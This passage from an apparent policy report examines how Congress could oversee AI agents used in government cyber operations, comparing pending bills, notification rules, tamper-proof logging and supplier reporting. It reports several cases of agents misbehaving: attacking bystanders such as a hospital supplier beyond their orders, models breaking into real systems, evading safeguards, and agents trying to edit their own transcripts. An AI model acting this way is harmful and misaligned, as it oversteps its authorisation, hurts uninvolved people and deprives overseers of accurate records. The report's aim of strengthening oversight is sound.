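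That answer mostly works, since somebody has to authorise an agent before it starts. But officials could still argue that a deployment does not qualify. The rule excludes defensive tools, and an attack on a hacker's server can look defensive to the people who order it. Planners who had never heard of the hospital supplier might also honestly see no risk to civilian infrastructure. Congress could drop both conditions and require notice whenever an agent enters a foreign network, but the committees might then receive far more notices than they could read.

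A government could also send a notice that meant very little. To prevent this, Malik and colleagues propose letting the committee question the technical staff who reviewed the deployment, in closed session. A false summary is easy to write, but several people would find it hard to keep telling the same false story through rounds of questions.

Malik and colleagues admit that political science research counts against their proposal. In 1984 McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for complaints. They argued that legislators prefer alarms because patrols take more time and effort. Questioning reviewers is a kind of patrol, but Malik and colleagues hope that a dated notice would make the job small enough to be worth doing. They know of no direct test. The monthly reviews of drone strikes are mildly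 encouraging, though they depended on one senator.

Where the law bars committees from reviewing current operations, one proposal would borrow from Canada's reasoned veto. The committee would receive the authorisation record within 72 hours, but a minister could postpone its review, with reasons, until the operation ended. Even if the committee had to wait months to use the record, holding a copy would protect against a repeat of the Iran case, in which Poindexter was able to destroy the finding because only one signed copy existed.

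The rule would cover only cyber operations that might affect civilian infrastructure, so it would not require notice of influence operations, such as using an agent to spread rumours about vaccines.

### The bills in Congress

Several bills before Congress would affect AI agents. None appears to have become law by early December 2026.

#### The intelligence bill

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) went to the full Senate on 20 May. Section 705 would require the director of national intelligence to report to the intelligence committees every 180 days on "any novel use of artificial intelligence technology" that an agency was considering for the next year. A use would be novel if the agency's inventory of AI uses did not list it, if it broke a restriction in that inventory, or if executive policy classed it as "high-impact".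 The reports would describe the risks, the safeguards, and the testing done and still needed.

The committees could therefore learn that the CIA was considering attack agents months before it used one, and could ask what had gone wrong in tests. But section 705 covers kinds of use rather than individual operations. Once the inventory listed "agents that disable servers", later operations of the same kind would not count as novel, and Congress would hear about them through section 705 only if the executive branch considered them high-impact. An agency that thought of a new use the day after one report could also start and finish a 90-day operation before the next.

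These gaps are tolerable for the CIA because a finding should tell the committees about the operation itself. Section 705 would help them understand it. Cyber Command needs no finding, and section 705 would not apply to it because it is not one of the intelligence agencies.

Section 707 would fund research on how the agencies' use of AI "could contribute to inadvertent escalation with foreign nations or actors". Researchers would simulate some of the scenarios and look for ways to prevent them. One listed concern is AI used under too much time pressure for anyone to check its output independently. The committees would receive a briefing within 180 days of the law's passage, but the research could start as late as day 90, so the briefing might be based on three months' work. Section 707 would meet none of an overseer's four needs, though the findings could help the committees identify which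 proposed operations to worry about.

A less prominent clause in section 703 comes closer to what overseers need. It requires a review of how agents identify themselves on the agencies' systems, including whether officials can trace each action to the "cleared individual on whose behalf" the agent is acting. The director would then consider rules for logging agents' actions and reversing unauthorised ones before issuing guidance on agents.

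These provisions aim to protect the government's secrets from its own agents. The logging clause covers what an agent does to "information within the intelligence community". An agent that wiped a hospital supplier's computers abroad might not touch any such information. Extending the clause to actions on foreign computers would take only a few more words and would do more for oversight than section 707.

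The bill also treats lethal targeting more strictly than cyber operations. Section 706 would require a label on intelligence that AI helped produce for lethal targeting, but not for a cyberattack. The label would name the AI system, its task, and a contact who could answer questions.

#### Gillibrand's bill

Of the pending bills, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) would do the most to help overseers of military AI agents. U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 2 June 2026. The Senate sent it to the Armed Services Committee, and no further action is apparent.

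It would require a senior official to approve "high-consequence" AI applications in writing before the Pentagon used them operationally. The official could rank no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The bill lists the main categories itself, including AI that supports cyber operations "intended or reasonably likely to create effects outside" the department's own systems. Before approving an application, the official would have to ensure that the department had:

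- tested it realistically and reviewed its legality;
- documented its intended targets or decisions, its limitations and the ways it could fail;
- set out how operators could stop it;
- arranged logs "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review".

One proposed reform would require the secretary of defense to notify the Armed Services committees 15 days before the first deployment of a cyber agent and to name the people accountable. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could give notice up to 48 hours after deployment. No current rule requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about a cyber agent in advance.

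The bill's main weakness is that the duty to notify applies only to the "initial operational deployment of a category" of application. If the military had already used one attack agent, it could probably launch the next hundred operations without another notice under this bill. The existing reports on cyber operations would continue, and a committee that knew about the agents would ask better questions about them, but those reports may leave out the agent or the hospital supplier.

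Another section of the bill would require the secretary to notify the Armed Services committees within seven days of discovering a "covered incident", which includes "unauthorized autonomous action" by a model. This is the only clause in the pending bills under which Congress might promptly learn of a step nobody had planned. However, an attack on the IT firm would not be unauthorised if the agent's orders covered "any system that gives access to the target". The clause also covers only behaviour that nobody had previously disclosed to the department, so it might not apply if another agent later wiped a bystander's machines in the same way.

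Another section of the bill would ban most autonomous weapons unless Congress approved the particular system. The bill defines them as weapon systems that can select and engage targets by themselves and, unlike the Pentagon's directive, does not exclude software. It lists cyber operations separately, which suggests that Gillibrand did not mean the ban to cover them. If the ban did cover them, the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE agents might be illegal unless Congress approved them. Such a broad ban also makes the bill harder to pass, so the reporting sections might be more likely to pass on their own.

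The bill would not apply to the CIA. It might push some operations to the agency by making the military route less attractive, but the president would then at least have to sign a finding.

#### The bill on commercial models

On 8 October, Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that Gillibrand and Jim Banks, a Republican senator, had proposed a second bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would require the Pentagon to issue rules "establishing reporting requirements for covered artificial intelligence contractors", which are generally companies with AI contracts of $100 million or more.

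These companies would have to disclose who can access their models and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report worrying behaviour once they knew it was important.

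The bill is mainly about spies and theft, but it could also affect who is held responsible when an agent does something it wasn't meant to do. If the supplier had to report that a model had attacked bystanders in tests, the Pentagon could not easily claim that nobody had warned it. However, the warning might never reach the officer who started the agent.

Congress would gain less. Vincent writes that the companies would report to the Pentagon, and mentions no duty to pass anything on to the committees. The rules would not cover a company with a smaller contract or the maker of a model that the military had downloaded for free.

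#### The defense act

These bills may have their best chance as parts of the annual defense act. Congress passed each of the last four intelligence authorisation acts as part of that year's defense act, so sections 705 and 707 could become law the same way.

The House approved its version of the 2027 act by 216 votes to 212, Williams reported in July (*House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version in June (Ripon Advance, *Rounds cheers committee passage of 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing those two texts (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026), so the full Senate had probably not voted by then. The two chambers must agree on one text before the president can sign it, and either could drop a reporting duty in the negotiations.

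The table compares the proposals, assuming that Congress passed each as described and that officials obeyed it.

| Proposal | A decision by an identifiable person | A description to compare with events | Notice in time to matter | A record of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeks's framework law | Yes, if it requires a signature | Depends on the detail it demands | Probably, for the plan | Not clear |
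| 72-hour notice | Yes | Partly: targets and foreseeable harm | Yes for the plan, no for an unplanned step | Partly: the committee holds the approval, but no log |
| Section 705 | No | No, only the type of use | Only for new or high-impact uses | No |
| S. 4656 | Yes | Partly: intended targets for a whole category | For the first use, and within a week for some incidents | Yes |
| Banks and Gillibrand's bill | No | No | No | Partly: the model's past behaviour |

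### What agencies could do without a new law

A president could order many of the safeguards in these bills without waiting for Congress. They would help while they lasted, but the next president could cancel them just as easily, as happened with the rules for drone strikes.

Officials could start by setting an agent's limits before launch. S. 4656 requires "defined temporal, geographic, environmental, and operational constraints" for the few autonomous weapons it allows. A weapon that could not finish its task within those constraints would have to stop or ask its operator. An agent under that rule would have paused before entering the IT firm. Geographic limits are less useful in cyberspace, where a company's data may be stored in several countries, so a list of permitted organisations would probably work better.

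Commanders will object that an agent inside a network with no outside connection cannot ask anyone. It can still stop. Some operations would then fail, which is a real drawback, but if the agent continued, nobody could reach it to interrupt a mistake.

Lawyers would also need to review an agent again whenever its model changed. After two of Anthropic's models broke into real systems, one carried on and the other stopped, so a legal opinion based on one model's behaviour would have been a poor guide to the other's. Suppliers update models often, and reviewers may not keep up. An agency could avoid this by approving a fixed version and using it until the next review, though it would then be running a slightly older model.

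Logs are more useful if the agent cannot change them. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to edit their transcripts, so the agency should store the log on a separate system where the agent can only add entries. Intelligence officers have good reason to object, since a full log of a deniable operation would prove who did it, and a thief or leaker could publish it. But agencies already keep findings and videos of drone strikes, which carry much the same risk. The log could stay on a classified network while the agent worked from rented computers. An agent with no outside connection could send its log only later, if at all, so deploying one might reasonably require approval from someone more senior.

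An expiry date on approvals would force someone to check the agent's log. Under S. 4656, congressional approval of a particular autonomous weapon would lapse after three years, and before seeking renewal the secretary would have to certify that the weapon had stayed within its limits. Three years is a long time for software, but shorter periods would also work. If approval for the militia operation had lasted 30 days, an official would have had to renew it twice, and might have noticed the hospital supplier the first time. Renewals can become a formality, but an official would sign with more care if the form required a list of every organisation the agent had entered without permission.

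S. 4656 would also require an accountable person, or chain of people, for each high-consequence application. Senior officials could name a captain to take the blame. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring that the person have authority that matches the risk and the "authority and practical ability" to stop the system. The authorisation record should also show who decided to use an agent instead of a human team, because the officer who starts the agent may have had no choice.

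Congress needs people who can read AI agents' logs. Deeks suggests a joint committee on AI whose permanent staff would act as an in-house think tank. Another committee could make oversight worse, since the intelligence and defense committees already share information poorly. The experts would help more if they worked for the existing committees on request. An engineer with the right clearance could search an agent's log for forbidden targets in an afternoon.

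Patel would also strengthen the agencies' own overseers. She wants Congress to set minimum staffing for the offices that protect privacy and civil rights, and to let them report directly to its committees. She also suggests splitting the role of the agencies' chief AI officers, who must both promote AI and check that it is safe, though she warns that this could isolate the safety reviewers from operations.

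### Could suppliers hold the government back?

Deeks also argues in Just Security that technology companies could restrain the executive, because agencies need their expertise and infrastructure. Many of these companies are bound to keep secrets, so officials can share classified plans with them. The public has some influence too, because companies that also sell outside government care what those customers think.

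The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested this argument. According to Vincent, relations broke down in early 2026 over limits on the military's use of Anthropic's Claude models, particularly for some kinds of surveillance and warfare. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The dispute was still unresolved in October.

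Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon could buy from other companies. The phrase "lawful operational use" suggests that the law would be the main limit on what the military did with those companies' models, and the law on cyber agents is loose. Patel had predicted in 2025 that AI companies would be unlikely to act as a check, because they were urging the government to adopt AI for national security and warning that regulation would slow innovation.

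Deeks's argument still holds in a weaker form. Without the dispute, voters might not have learned that the military wanted fewer limits on its use of AI. The dispute also set the Pentagon back somewhat, because it lost access to a leading company's models. Companies might have more effect if several of them refused the same use.

Relying on suppliers is also open to a democratic objection, because nobody elected them. A company that can veto a military operation may veto one that the elected government and the committees both support. Companies are entitled to decide what they sell, but they shouldn't have the final word on what a democracy does in secret.

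Suppliers are more useful as witnesses because they know how their models behave in tests and, if they host an agent, may hold a log that the agency does not control. The two Gillibrand bills would require them to report some of this information. S. 4656 would also require the Pentagon to notify Congress.

Some companies may move from selling software to carrying out operations under the White House's August 2026 memorandum on hacking foreign criminal groups. A firm that makes its money from these operations has little reason to restrain them, and an AI agent could let a small firm run many of them at once.

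Section 613 of the intelligence bill would forbid intelligence agencies from supporting a private company's offensive cyber operation unless the company was acting on the agency's behalf and under its supervision, or the president had authorised the company to conduct it. The committee wrote this three months before the White House memorandum, and it is unclear how the two would fit together. The president might claim that approving the programme authorised every operation in it. On a stricter reading, the president would have to authorise each operation, which would identify a person responsible for it. Section 613 would not require anyone to tell Congress under either reading.
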